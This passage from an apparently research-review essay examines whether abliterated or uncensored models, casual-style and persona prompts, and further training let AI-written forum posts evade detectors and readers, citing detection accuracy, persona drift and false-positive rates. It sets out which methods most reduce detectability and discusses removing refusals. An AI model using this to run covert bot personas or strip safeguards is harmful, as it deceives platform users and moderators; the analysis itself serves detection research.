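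Fafuła argues that an uncensored model is not just a less inhibited version of the original, because a loss of inhibition should have raised confidence in both models. The argument has some force, but two models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the drop in confidence for Gemma was tiny.

The results on register are mixed. Hedging is part of the assistant register, so a model that uses fewer words of doubt moves away from it. But concessions are typical of careful, balanced prose, and extra length makes a text less like a quick comment. Together, the changes produce a different formal style rather than a casual one.

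The study covers only one task in one language, Polish, and the same account made both abliterated models. The list of doubt words was supposed to be fixed before the experiment, but Fafuła settled it after the experiment had started. A study of English forum replies might find different changes or none.

Fafuła also found that the effects of a faulty file or compression can easily be mistaken for those of abliteration. The altered Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła discarded those results and ran that part again with the correct file. An earlier pilot had compared two models compressed in different ways, and its main finding about doubt did not hold up with uncompressed versions. Many people run compressed copies, and Sokhansanj found that more than half of the modified models used a format designed for home computers.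 When users report that an uncensored model writes differently, either problem may be responsible.

### What this means for the assistant register

The evidence suggests that an abliterated model keeps most of the assistant register. It loses the refusal message, with its "sorry" and "cannot", which can expose a bot that posts one by accident. But when it answers a prompt that the original model would also have answered, it still opens with a compliment, keeps an even structure and gives tidy advice.

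Research on model internals gives another, indirect reason to expect this. When Anand and colleagues removed randomly chosen directions from four models, Pangram's detection rates fell by at most 1.6 percentage points, so editing a model's internals doesn't by itself erase the style. They did not test the refusal direction, so refusal and style may still overlap somewhat.

An abliterated model also seems to follow instructions about as well as the original. If someone tells both to write like a forum user, their writing should change about equally. Any casual tone would then come mostly from the instruction.

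### Are uncensored models harder to detect?

In *Unmasking the Imposters*, the most relevant study of detection, Tuck and Verma (2024) compared official versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 with uncensored versions from the Dolphin and Hermes families. They trained every model further on tweets, then gave each the same instruction to reword human tweets while keeping the emotion. For each model, they trained detectors on a mix of its tweets and human ones, then tested them on 886 other tweets, half of them written by people. The table shows the accuracy of one detector, BERTweet; guessing would give 50%.

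| Model | Official version | Dolphin version | Hermes version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 90.7% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Mistral | 93.0% | 89.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2 | 94.0% | 84.0% | not tested |

Detectors were less accurate on text from every uncensored version. Tuck and Verma conclude that removing moderation lets models imitate human language more closely and seriously weakens detectors.

The results don't isolate the effect of removing refusals, though. The makers of Dolphin and Hermes trained their models on different example answers from those used for the official models, so the models differed in much more than their refusals. These other differences could matter a lot. With Hermes, accuracy dropped by 17 points for the Mistral version but by only 1.2 points for the Llama version, a drop small enough to be due to chance. If the loss of refusals were the main cause, the two drops would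 probably be more similar. Tuck and Verma also describe the Mistral version of Hermes as optimised for code, which is another difference from the official model.

The extra training on tweets had probably already moved the official models away from the assistant register, so the experiment can't show whether uncensoring would have done so. The direct measurements of style also differed only slightly. A typical tweet contained 15.65 different words if a person wrote it, 15.62 if an uncensored model did and 15.35 if an official model did. The official group included GPT-4o, which had no uncensored counterpart.

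Even the hardest case in the table is not strictly undetectable, since 76% is well above guessing. But it is still a weak result for a moderator, particularly because the detector had trained on tweets from the same model.

No published study seems to have compared detection rates for an official model and an abliterated copy with everything else held constant. Such a test would give both models the same system prompt and the same harmless forum threads, so that neither had reason to refuse. It would use uncompressed versions with identical formatting and compare replies of similar length, because abliteration may make replies longer. A third version with a random direction removed would show whether any difference came from losing refusals or just from editing the model. Researchers could compare detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, using several detectors and human readers. If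 the second premise is right, detection should fall sharply only for the abliterated copy, but the results on disclaimers suggest a much smaller difference.

### Hostility and partisanship

Uncensoring might still help a bot imitate people by making it willing to be rude or openly partisan. People on forums insult each other and take sides, so a model that stays polite and balanced may stand out. No study cited here tests this hypothesis directly, but several are relevant to parts of it.

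Some evidence suggests that safety tuning makes models write less toxic and less combative text. *ToxiGAN* (2026), a paper on producing toxic text to train hate-speech classifiers, reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 often avoided or failed to write openly toxic text even when prompted for it, and suggests that safety tuning may be the reason. Barolo notes that when researchers simulate social media discussions with safety-tuned models, the simulated users often drift towards consensus instead of sustaining the conflict real platforms are known for. In Tuck and Verma's data, most official models wrote less toxic tweets than people did, and some uncensored ones came closer to the human level.

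The Llama 3 models were exceptions to the pattern in those tweets. The official model did not consistently avoid toxic language, while its uncensored versions were comparatively mild. Removing refusals makes a model able to write hostile text, but the model won't necessarily do so often.

Hostile text can also be unconvincing. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) reports that models' toxic writing was repetitive and lacked the variety of human insults. Systems trained on this writing to clean up toxic language did worse than those trained on human examples. A bot that can be abusive may still be detectable because it repeats the same few insults.

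Simulated users can also be more toxic than real ones. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with real discussions on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The simulated discussions had an average toxicity score of 0.143, against 0.119 for the real ones. Much of the excess was in the posts that opened threads, whereas hostility on Voat was more concentrated in the replies. The simulated users' toxicity also followed the personality traits in their persona instructions, so the instructions clearly affected how hostile they were.

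Taking a side doesn't guarantee that a model will sound like a real partisan either. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared tweets by Democratic and Republican users with models' imitations of them. As the number of tweets grew, the models' vocabulary became less varied than the users', though showing the models real tweets narrowed the gap.

The hypothesis also applies to only some of what people post. A bot in a heated political thread may have to insult someone to fit in, which an official model might refuse to do, but a bot can recommend a kitchen knife without insulting anyone.

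## What an instruction to write casually changes

An instruction to write casually changes a model's writing a great deal. The third premise is that it removes whatever is left of the assistant register, but in a large test on tweets it mostly replaced one recognisable style with another, because the models exaggerated some features of casual writing and neglected others. Further training on real posts brought the text much closer to human writing, but it alters the model itself, unlike an instruction.

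### How a system prompt acts

The model calculates the probability of each next token from all the text so far, including the system prompt. An instruction there can therefore make some words more likely and others less likely, without changing the model's weights.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation of why a few words about a writer can have such broad effects. To predict how a forum thread continues, a model has to learn how many kinds of people write, including their goals and personalities. Post-training then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. On this account, a persona instruction works as evidence about who is writing. In simplified form:

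P(next word) = Σ P(writer) × P(next word | writer)

The sum runs over kinds of writer. P(writer) is how likely each kind is, given the text so far, and the last term is how likely that kind of writer is to use the word next. Suppose an assistant opens a reply with "Great" 40% of the time and a forum regular 1% of the time. If the context makes the assistant 98% likely, the model opens with "Great" about 39% of the time. If an instruction lowers that probability to 20%, the model opens with "Great" about 9% of the time, so the tell is much rarer but still present.

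A real model has no explicit list of writers, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the result may be closer to an assistant imitating a forum user than to a real forum user.

Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who identified "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the difference between the model's average activity when it shows the trait and its average activity when it doesn't. System prompts, examples in the prompt and further training can all shift a model along the same vectors. Instructions and training may therefore work partly through the same internal patterns, although only training makes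 the change permanent.

### Where the casual voices are

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a wider range of characters. They used system prompts to give three open-weight models 275 roles, such as consultant, bartender and ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed.

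In all three models, the largest difference was between roles that resemble an assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, and roles that don't, such as bard and ghost. The models' default behaviour was close to that of the assistant-like roles. Traits far from the default included "flippant", "irreverent" and "sarcastic", which would describe many forum users better than "methodical" or "calm".

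Lu and colleagues found nearly the same dimensions in the pretrained version of Gemma 2, the only one of the three models that allowed this comparison. Casual voices therefore probably exist before post-training and remain available after it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to its assistant character, which makes the third premise more plausible.

In Gemma, a separate persona dimension ran from informal roles, such as bartender and podcaster, to systematic ones, such as theorist, so a model may be able to become more informal while otherwise staying close to the assistant. The persona dimensions also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answers, so changing the persona may not change some habits of sentence structure.

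### Casual tweets on eleven topics

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested how an instruction to write casually changes a model's text. They collected 1,000 human tweets on each of eleven controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. They used only tweets from before March 2022, when few would have been machine-written. They had GPT-4o summarise each tweet's topic and stance, then told four models to express the same view in a casual, social media style.

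Dawkins and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Llama 3 models. They call these "base models", by which they mean the ordinary instruction-tuned chat models before any extra training. None of the four is uncensored or only pretrained. The researchers also trained each model further on a separate set of human tweets and gave the resulting versions the same task.

To compare the tweets, they used an effect size called the rank-biserial correlation:

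R = P(model's tweet has more) − P(human's tweet has more)

The two tweets are picked at random, one from each group, and "more" means more of the feature being compared. R is 0 if neither group tends to have more of the feature, 1 if every model tweet has more than every human one, and −1 in the opposite case. Dawkins and colleagues treat values between −0.1 and 0.1 as no effect. The table shows some of the GPT-4o results.

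| Feature | Instruction only | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Nominalizations | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |

With the instruction alone, GPT-4o used far too many emojis. A detector that measured only emoji use would have an AUC of 0.96 on these tweets (the effect size plus 1, divided by 2). GPT-4o's tweets were also too long, averaging about 210 characters compared with 140 for people's tweets, and they rarely mentioned other users or included links.

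The instruction reversed part of the assistant register. Models' essays contain far fewer pronouns than people's, but in their tweets all four models used more first-person pronouns than people did. They also used more verbs for inner states, such as "think" and "believe". However, every model still used more nominalizations and descriptive adjectives than people did, and both are typical of the assistant register.

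The two GPT models used less internet slang than people, and the two Llama models used more. The larger Llama model tended to write "omg" and "ppl", where people more often wrote "lol" and "u". It also began many tweets with "Can't believe", whereas people used "believe" in many different ways. A model can therefore match people's overall level of slang or emotion and still be recognisable by the words it repeats.

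The result for contractions is less reliable than the others. People often leave out the apostrophe, as in "I cant believe it", and the software that counted contractions missed these cases, so it underestimated the human rate. The models did not make more typos than people, and GPT-4o made slightly fewer.

### How detectable the tweets were

Dawkins and colleagues then tested whether software and people could tell the tweets apart. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o. Guessing would give 50%.

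| Detector or reader | Instruction only | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row is strong evidence against the third premise. After a casual instruction, a detector with suitable training still made almost no mistakes. It did nearly as well on the other three models, with at least 99% accuracy. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a human tweet to reword instead of only a topic and stance, accuracy fell to between 87% and 94%, still far higher than after further training.

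Human readers did much worse. The researchers recruited 250 people online to judge 30 tweets each, and discarded the answers of those who failed to spot obvious machine text. The remaining readers did only a little better than guessing, even on tweets that GPT-4o wrote with only the instruction. They expected machine tweets to be formal, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. These cues helped with the instruction-only tweets but misled readers when the model had further training.

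The accuracy figures overstate how well the detectors would work for a moderator who must avoid false accusations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the specially trained detector still detected all the tweets GPT-4o wrote from instructions alone, but only 13% of those it wrote after further training. At the same rate, GPTZero, which was not trained for the task, detected as few as 12% of the tweets from some chat models, and no more than 5% once the models had been trained further.

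The specially trained detector also had an unrealistic advantage because it was trained on tweets from the same model whose tweets it had to detect. Detectors trained only on the chat models' tweets were 50% to 56% accurate on tweets from the further-trained versions, little better than chance. In real use, nobody outside a covert campaign would have its privately trained model to generate training tweets.

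Dawkins and colleagues removed all mentions and links before testing to study the language itself. The further-trained models produced unrealistic mentions and links, and the detector did better when these were left in. The researchers also note that detectors may do better on sites where posts are longer than tweets, such as Reddit. All four models date from 2024, and newer models may overshoot less or in different ways.

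### Why too much casualness is a tell

A feature found in human writing can still give a model away if the model overuses it. Suppose 30% of human posts on a forum contain typos, and a model told to make typos includes them in 95% of its posts. A post by the model is then about 3.2 times as likely as a human post to contain a typo (0.95/0.30), while a human post is 14 times as likely as one by the model to contain none (0.70/0.05).

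A typo alone is still weak evidence if bots are rare. If the model wrote 200 of a forum's 10,000 posts, only about 6% of the posts with typos would come from the model. A detector can do much better by combining many features, such as the emojis, length and lack of mentions in GPT-4o's tweets.

It is uncertain why models overshoot. One likely reason is that a request for casual style makes the most conspicuously casual writing more probable, including parodies of the style. The instruction also applies to every post. A person who sometimes uses emojis leaves them out of most posts, but a model told to sound casual may add obvious signs of casualness to each one.

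### What is hard to put into an instruction

Some features of casual writing, such as short replies, lower-case letters and slang, are easy to request and to check at a glance. Models also follow instructions about overall formality fairly well. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Google's Gemini imitated users of a science forum and matched the formality of their comments about 74% of the time.

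Emotional tone was harder to match. Gemini's comments were angrier and less joyful than those it was imitating. Other studies found errors in the opposite direction. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found less disagreement, less emotional language and fewer informal words in simulated conversations than in human ones. The direction of the error may depend on the forum and the task.

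Variation between posts is also hard to specify, because it is a property of the whole set. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) examined attempts to make models' mathematics problems and feedback to students more diverse, including direct requests for diversity. Leading models' texts still overlapped in wording 66% more than texts by people, and some of the gains were superficial. For example, problems that asked students to interpret something used a much larger vocabulary than before, but such problems still made up less than 5% of the total. A forum bot might similarly vary its wording while giving the same kind of answer every time.

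People also differ in what they bother to say. Someone who reads a post about a broken dishwasher might write "same here", ask which brand it is, complain about a landlord or scroll on. An instruction to sound casual doesn't specify which of these to do, so the model may well give a complete answer with slang added. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), some participants said they recognised simulated Reddit discussions by the lack of typos and slang, which an instruction could address. Others mentioned repetitive text, generic responses and a lack of genuine personal opinions, which are much harder to fix with an instruction.

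References to shared events require knowledge as well as style. A regular may refer to last week's argument or a joke that only members understand, but a model can do so accurately only if the details are in its training data or someone supplies them. Mentions and links also have to point to a real user or page that fits the conversation. Dawkins and colleagues add that the language of social media changes quickly, so the gap could be wider for current posts than for the older tweets they studied.

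### Descriptions, rules, samples and further training

Ways of telling a model how to write differ in how much information they give it. A description of a person might mention age, job and interests, and leave the model to infer the style. A style rule specifies particular features, such as slang. Sample posts show the style directly, and further training changes the model's weights so that the style becomes its default.

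A description can produce more varied writing than a rule. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), Truong, Fogliato and colleagues had models rewrite test questions in the voices of 1,200 invented people, and the rewrites varied more than the originals. They avoided specific style rules because earlier work by Arora and colleagues had found that such rules limited variety. Rules also matched the writing of demographic groups less well than naming the group did. But greater variety isn't necessarily realistic, and Truong and colleagues don't claim that their personas write like real people. *More Is Not More* (2026), which studies simulated opinions, cites research showing that models with persona descriptions underestimate how much people differ.

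Giving a model writing samples avoids the need to describe a style, but models imitate some kinds of writing much better than others. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked models to write texts from summaries of originals, with or without five samples by the original's author. The originals were emails, news articles, blogs and Reddit posts by 400 ordinary writers. Software trained to recognise authorship then compared each model's text with the original. The table shows how often it attributed GPT-4o's text and the original to the same person.

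| Kind of text | Summary only | With five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blogs | 8% | 19% |

The samples helped in every case, but informal writing remained much harder to imitate than formal writing. Giving the models up to ten samples made little further difference. In the main test, GPTZero classed at most 21% of the imitated Reddit posts as human, though the share varied considerably with the model and the choice of samples. Wang and colleagues suggest that personal style is too subtle for a model to pick up fully from a few texts.

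In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) showed a Qwen3 model three of a user's past replies on X, along with the posts they answered, and asked it to reply to another post in the same style. They gave the same task to a version further trained on other users' replies. In both English and German, the further-trained version was closer to human replies on every measure, including grammar and emotion. The version without this training used conjunctions differently from people and sounded positive too often, and its replies were the easiest to detect.

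Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found the same contrast in literary imitation. Detectors flagged far less of the text as AI-written when the model had been trained further than when it had only been given instructions and samples.

The effect described in the premise therefore comes mostly from further training rather than from the instruction. Uncensoring a model by removing its refusals does not supply this training, so someone who downloads an abliterated model and adds a persona instruction will probably get results closer to GPT-4o's emoji-filled tweets than to the tweets from the further-trained version of GPT-4o.

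### How long a persona lasts

A persona can also fade during a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others contained ordinary requests, such as for recipes or travel plans.

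In both kinds, the models gradually lost the character's style and knowledge and more often broke character, for instance by identifying themselves as language models. Their answers became more like those of the same models without a persona. The decline was steeper with ordinary requests, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that practical questions and well-defined tasks kept models close to their default assistant character. A forum bot that answers questions about dishwashers may therefore be more likely to slip back into the assistant register than one that talks about itself.

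Fading can begin much sooner than the hundredth round. A research review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds. One possible cause is that the model gives the system prompt less weight as the conversation grows. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured this weight as the share of the model's attention that goes to the system prompt:

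π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_s

Here t is the number of tokens so far, s is the number in the system prompt, and each α is the share of attention that one system-prompt token receives. If the model spread its attention evenly, π(t) would be s/t, so a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000. But the measured share levelled off while the model wrote a single turn, so length alone can't explain the decline. The study found that drift and falling attention occur together, but did not show that one causes the other.

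These results matter most for bots that argue with the same person for many rounds. A bot that writes one comment per thread, and is given its instructions each time, has little chance to drift. Further training may help a persona last. In the simulated civic meetings of *Point of Order* (2025), training reduced the average change in how recognisable each speaker was from 0.128 to 0.080, but it helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

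A software fault can also make a model lose its persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) notes that several programs for running AI agents have lost the system prompt when resuming an earlier session. The old messages may still show the model how the persona wrote, but without the system prompt it keeps the persona less reliably, and a bot could return to the assistant register mid-thread.

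## How well detection software copes with persona prompts

How well software detects comments that models write under a persona prompt depends mostly on what the detector was trained on. Detectors trained on similar text still recognise most such comments, which counts against the fourth premise, that software and readers have nothing to go on without the recognisable AI style. Detectors that measure only the predictability of the wording often do little better than guessing on short comments. The best commercial products do well even on passages of under 50 words, but on a forum with few bots they could still flag about as many human comments as bot comments.

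### What each kind of detector has to know in advance

Some detectors measure only how predictable a text's wording is. They need a threshold and a language model to calculate the probabilities, but no examples of machine-written text. One common measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the tokens' average surprisal (in natural logarithms). A perplexity of 11 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to score answers to questions. The median perplexity was 11.4 for ChatGPT's answers and 44.3 for people's. Across several such models and two collections of answers, perplexity alone gave AUCs of about 0.89 to 0.93.

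Fast-DetectGPT, mentioned earlier, compares each word with what the scoring model would expect at that point:

score = (Σ log p(token) − Σ expected log p) / √(Σ variance of log p)

The sums run over all the tokens. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2. The expected log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The more likely word has a log probability of −0.22, above expectation, and the other has −1.61, far below it. A text that keeps using the more likely words gets a high score, which counts as evidence that a machine wrote it. Binoculars is similar but compares the predictions of two language models.

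Trained classifiers depend on suitable labelled examples. Baidya and colleagues trained several on two collections of answers, one by people and ChatGPT and the other by people and Mistral. The classifiers' AUCs were at least 0.994 on new answers from the collection used in training. However, one classifier trained on the ChatGPT collection had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.61 on the Mistral collection. It gave the human answers there an average score of 0.85 out of 1, so at the usual threshold it would have flagged most of them as machine-written. More than two thirds of its training questions came from the same Reddit forum as the questions in the Mistral collection, so the failure may have had more to do with how the two collections were prepared than with their subjects. Unfamiliar models caused less trouble when the questions came from the collection used in training. Under that condition,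 another classifier had an AUC of at least 0.976 on answers by five models absent from its training data.

People can also ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote a text. GPT-4o mini reached an AUC of 0.91 at best, well below the trained classifiers' scores on familiar text. A Mistral model did no better than chance at recognising its own answers.

Commercial products use both approaches. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on how predictable the wording is and how much that varies over the text. Pangram's makers say they repeatedly look for human texts that the detector wrongly flags and train it on them. Customers don't need to supply their own examples, but they depend on the company's choice of training data, and the company can update its detector without notice.

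### Detectability as a relation

Whether a text is detectable depends on the detector and its training data as well as on the text. This probably explains why, in the study by Anand and colleagues, Pangram rarely flagged pretrained models' text, while DivEye, which had been trained on such text, usually recognised it. Dawkins and colleagues found a similar contrast with tweets that a small Llama model had reworded. At a false positive rate of 1%, a classifier they had trained for the task caught 86% to 99% of these tweets, but no word-probability measure caught more than 22%.

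*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) found that many detectors' predictions tended to reverse on literary text in a strongly personal style, because features that usually separate human from machine text had the opposite effect. Similarly, a detector that has learned to associate slang with people might rate a model's "omg" and "ppl" as more human than real tweets. Training the detector on that model's tweets would instead lead it to treat those words as signs of machine text.

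### Nine models imitating social media users

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested persona descriptions on social media replies. They took 20 replies each from 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. ChatGPT wrote a description of each user's interests, usual topics and way of communicating, based on other replies by that user. Given this description and a real post, nine open-weight models each wrote a one-sentence reply in the user's style.

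For each model and site, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's replies and an equal number of human ones, then tested it on replies left out of training. When the prompt included the persona description, accuracy was at least 85% for every model and site, and was lowest on X.

Adding a persona description to a bare request for a reply left most models about as detectable as before or made them slightly easier to detect. Samples of the user's posts lowered detection accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and related earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. With the best combination for each pretrained model, accuracy was between 75% and 85%. Pagan and colleagues report overall accuracy of 70% to 80% after all their attempts to make the replies more human.

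In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, further training helped the instruction-tuned models most, but made some pretrained models' replies easier to detect. In Dawkins and colleagues' experiment, it brought generated tweets much closer to human ones. The results may differ because Pagan and colleagues added the training last, after samples and earlier posts had already supplied much of the same information.

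Four of the nine models were pretrained, and they were almost always harder to detect than the instruction-tuned ones. This supports the earlier evidence that post-training adds much of the recognisable style. But the pretrained models were still detectable, so the classifier must also have used other features.

Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on interpretable features to find out what made the replies detectable. Toxicity was among the most useful features on all three sites. On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis also mattered, as they did for the casual tweets described earlier. On Bluesky and Reddit, reply length and average word length were more important. Reply length may have differed partly because the researchers had asked for a single sentence. In the most human-looking versions, hashtags and emojis became less useful and average word length became the strongest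 clue, while differences in toxicity and emotional tone remained.

An uncensored model might match people's hostility more closely, but none of the nine models had been deliberately altered to remove refusals. Results from the pretrained models, which have no safety tuning, suggest that allowing a model to be rude would not be enough to match that hostility.

The replies that looked more human also matched less closely what the person had actually said. To measure this, the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists a and b for the two replies:

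similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The median fell from 0.25 with the persona description to 0.20 with the best combination on Reddit, and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. This is a serious problem for researchers who want to simulate particular people. It matters less to bot operators, who need only plausible replies unless they want to promote a specific message.

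All nine models are much less capable than the best open-weight models of late 2026. Eight were small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Apertus families. The ninth was a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The Mistral models go back to 2023, and the newest model, Apertus, dates from September 2025. More capable models may not be much harder to detect, since the large Llama was no harder to detect than the small one. But *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that smaller models' messages tended to be easier to detect, so the 85% figure may be too high for current models.

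### Detectors that have not seen the style before

The classifiers in Pagan and colleagues' study were trained on replies from the model they had to detect. Ready-made detectors lack this advantage, and some can fail when the style changes. *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) found that scores from QuillBot's commercial detector mostly collapsed after a model rewrote AI answers in other writers' styles. However, the study had no baseline of ordinary rewrites, so it can't show whether the change of style caused the drop.

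Other results are less dramatic. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) applied three existing detectors to texts that models had tailored to particular groups and social media platforms. The detectors caught about three quarters of these texts on average, from 72% in Ukrainian to 82% in Hungarian. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) found that persona prompts made it harder for a language model to tell machine-written reflections from students' own.

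Rewording text doesn't always make it harder to detect. When Baidya and colleagues used a small model to lightly reword ChatGPT's answers to sound more informal, the detection AUC rose in nine of ten comparisons. They suggest that the second model added its own patterns to ChatGPT's.

Epoch AI tested commercial detectors on much newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote one set of passages from a short, plain prompt and another imitating an author whose work it had been shown. The passages were about 500 words long, and the human-written ones all predated ChatGPT. The table shows the results for blog posts, the most informal of the three kinds of writing tested.

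| Detector | Human posts wrongly flagged | Plainly prompted posts missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Originality.ai | 1% | 0% | 19% |

Imitation clearly helped the models evade detection, but all three detectors still caught most of the imitated blog posts. They missed at most 5% of the imitated fiction and between 24% and 29% of the imitated scientific writing. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss, so the detectors did partly flag a few of the texts counted as misses. The test shows that commercial detectors can recognise text from recent models even when it isn't in their default style, at least when it is much longer than a typical comment.

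### How often detectors flag people

The best products rarely flag human writing of this length. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on Epoch AI's 495 human passages, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found none on 200 older human texts, drawn from a collection that includes Reddit posts. But a count of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of human texts, the chance that it flags none of n texts is:

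P(no false positives) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts still has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 200. A test of that size with no false flags therefore can't rule out a 1.5% rate, which would mean about 147 false flags among 9,800 human comments.

Originality.ai did worse in Epoch AI's test, wrongly flagging 19 passages, 16 of them fiction. An earlier test by the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, found that Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. The detectors' error rates evidently depend on the writers and genres tested. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) cites a study of 13 detectors whose false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

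*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites earlier work by Liang and colleagues showing that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. A low average false-positive rate for well-known authors is therefore weak evidence of how detectors will perform on a forum where many people write in a second language.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on which labels count as an accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

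People who use AI only to tidy up their writing are a harder case. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals, but after a language model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether these flags are errors depends on what the detector is meant to find. A model did change the text, but a moderator looking for bots would be wrong to ban someone who had only asked a chatbot to correct their grammar.

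### Why short comments are harder

Many detectors add up weak evidence from each token, so a short text gives them less evidence. If a detector averages its evidence over n tokens, the random variation in its scores shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose that at 400 tokens, machine texts score three standard deviations higher than human ones on average. At 25 tokens, the scores are spread four times as widely, so the gap is only 0.75 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.70.

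The wider spread can also produce false positives. In the same example, a threshold that flags 1% of human texts at 400 tokens would flag about 28% of them at 25 tokens. Detectors that adjust for length may avoid this problem but still miss more machine texts at short lengths.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that shortening texts can cause both missed detections and false positives. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32% when texts were shortened to 50 words. Its false positive rate stayed at 1%, probably because its formula already divides by the expected variation. The detection rate of RADAR, a trained classifier, rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. Binoculars' results changed little.

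A separate threshold for short texts can reduce false accusations, though the detector may miss more machine-written text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a classifier for Kazakh wrongly flagged 13.2% of 50-word human excerpts at its default threshold, despite having been trained on some short texts. A threshold chosen for that length reduced this to 1.3%, and the classifier still caught 67.3% of the machine-written excerpts.

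Commercial detectors did better in an audit of short passages. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared human passages with versions by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the results for passages under 50 words, with ranges covering the four models.

| Kind of text | False positives, GPTZero | False positives, Pangram | Missed by GPTZero | Missed by Pangram |
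|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.5–13.4% | 0–1.5% |
| Blog posts | 1.7% | 0% | 0–13.8% | 0–3.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 3.3% | 2.5% | 6.7–20.0% | 0–6.7% |

These are good results for such short texts, especially Pangram's. But they come from only about 160 human passages and 160 from each model, and the models were matching the content of a human original rather than playing a forum user. Persona-style text may well be harder to detect, since GPTZero missed most of the casual tweets written by some chat models at a false positive rate of 1%.

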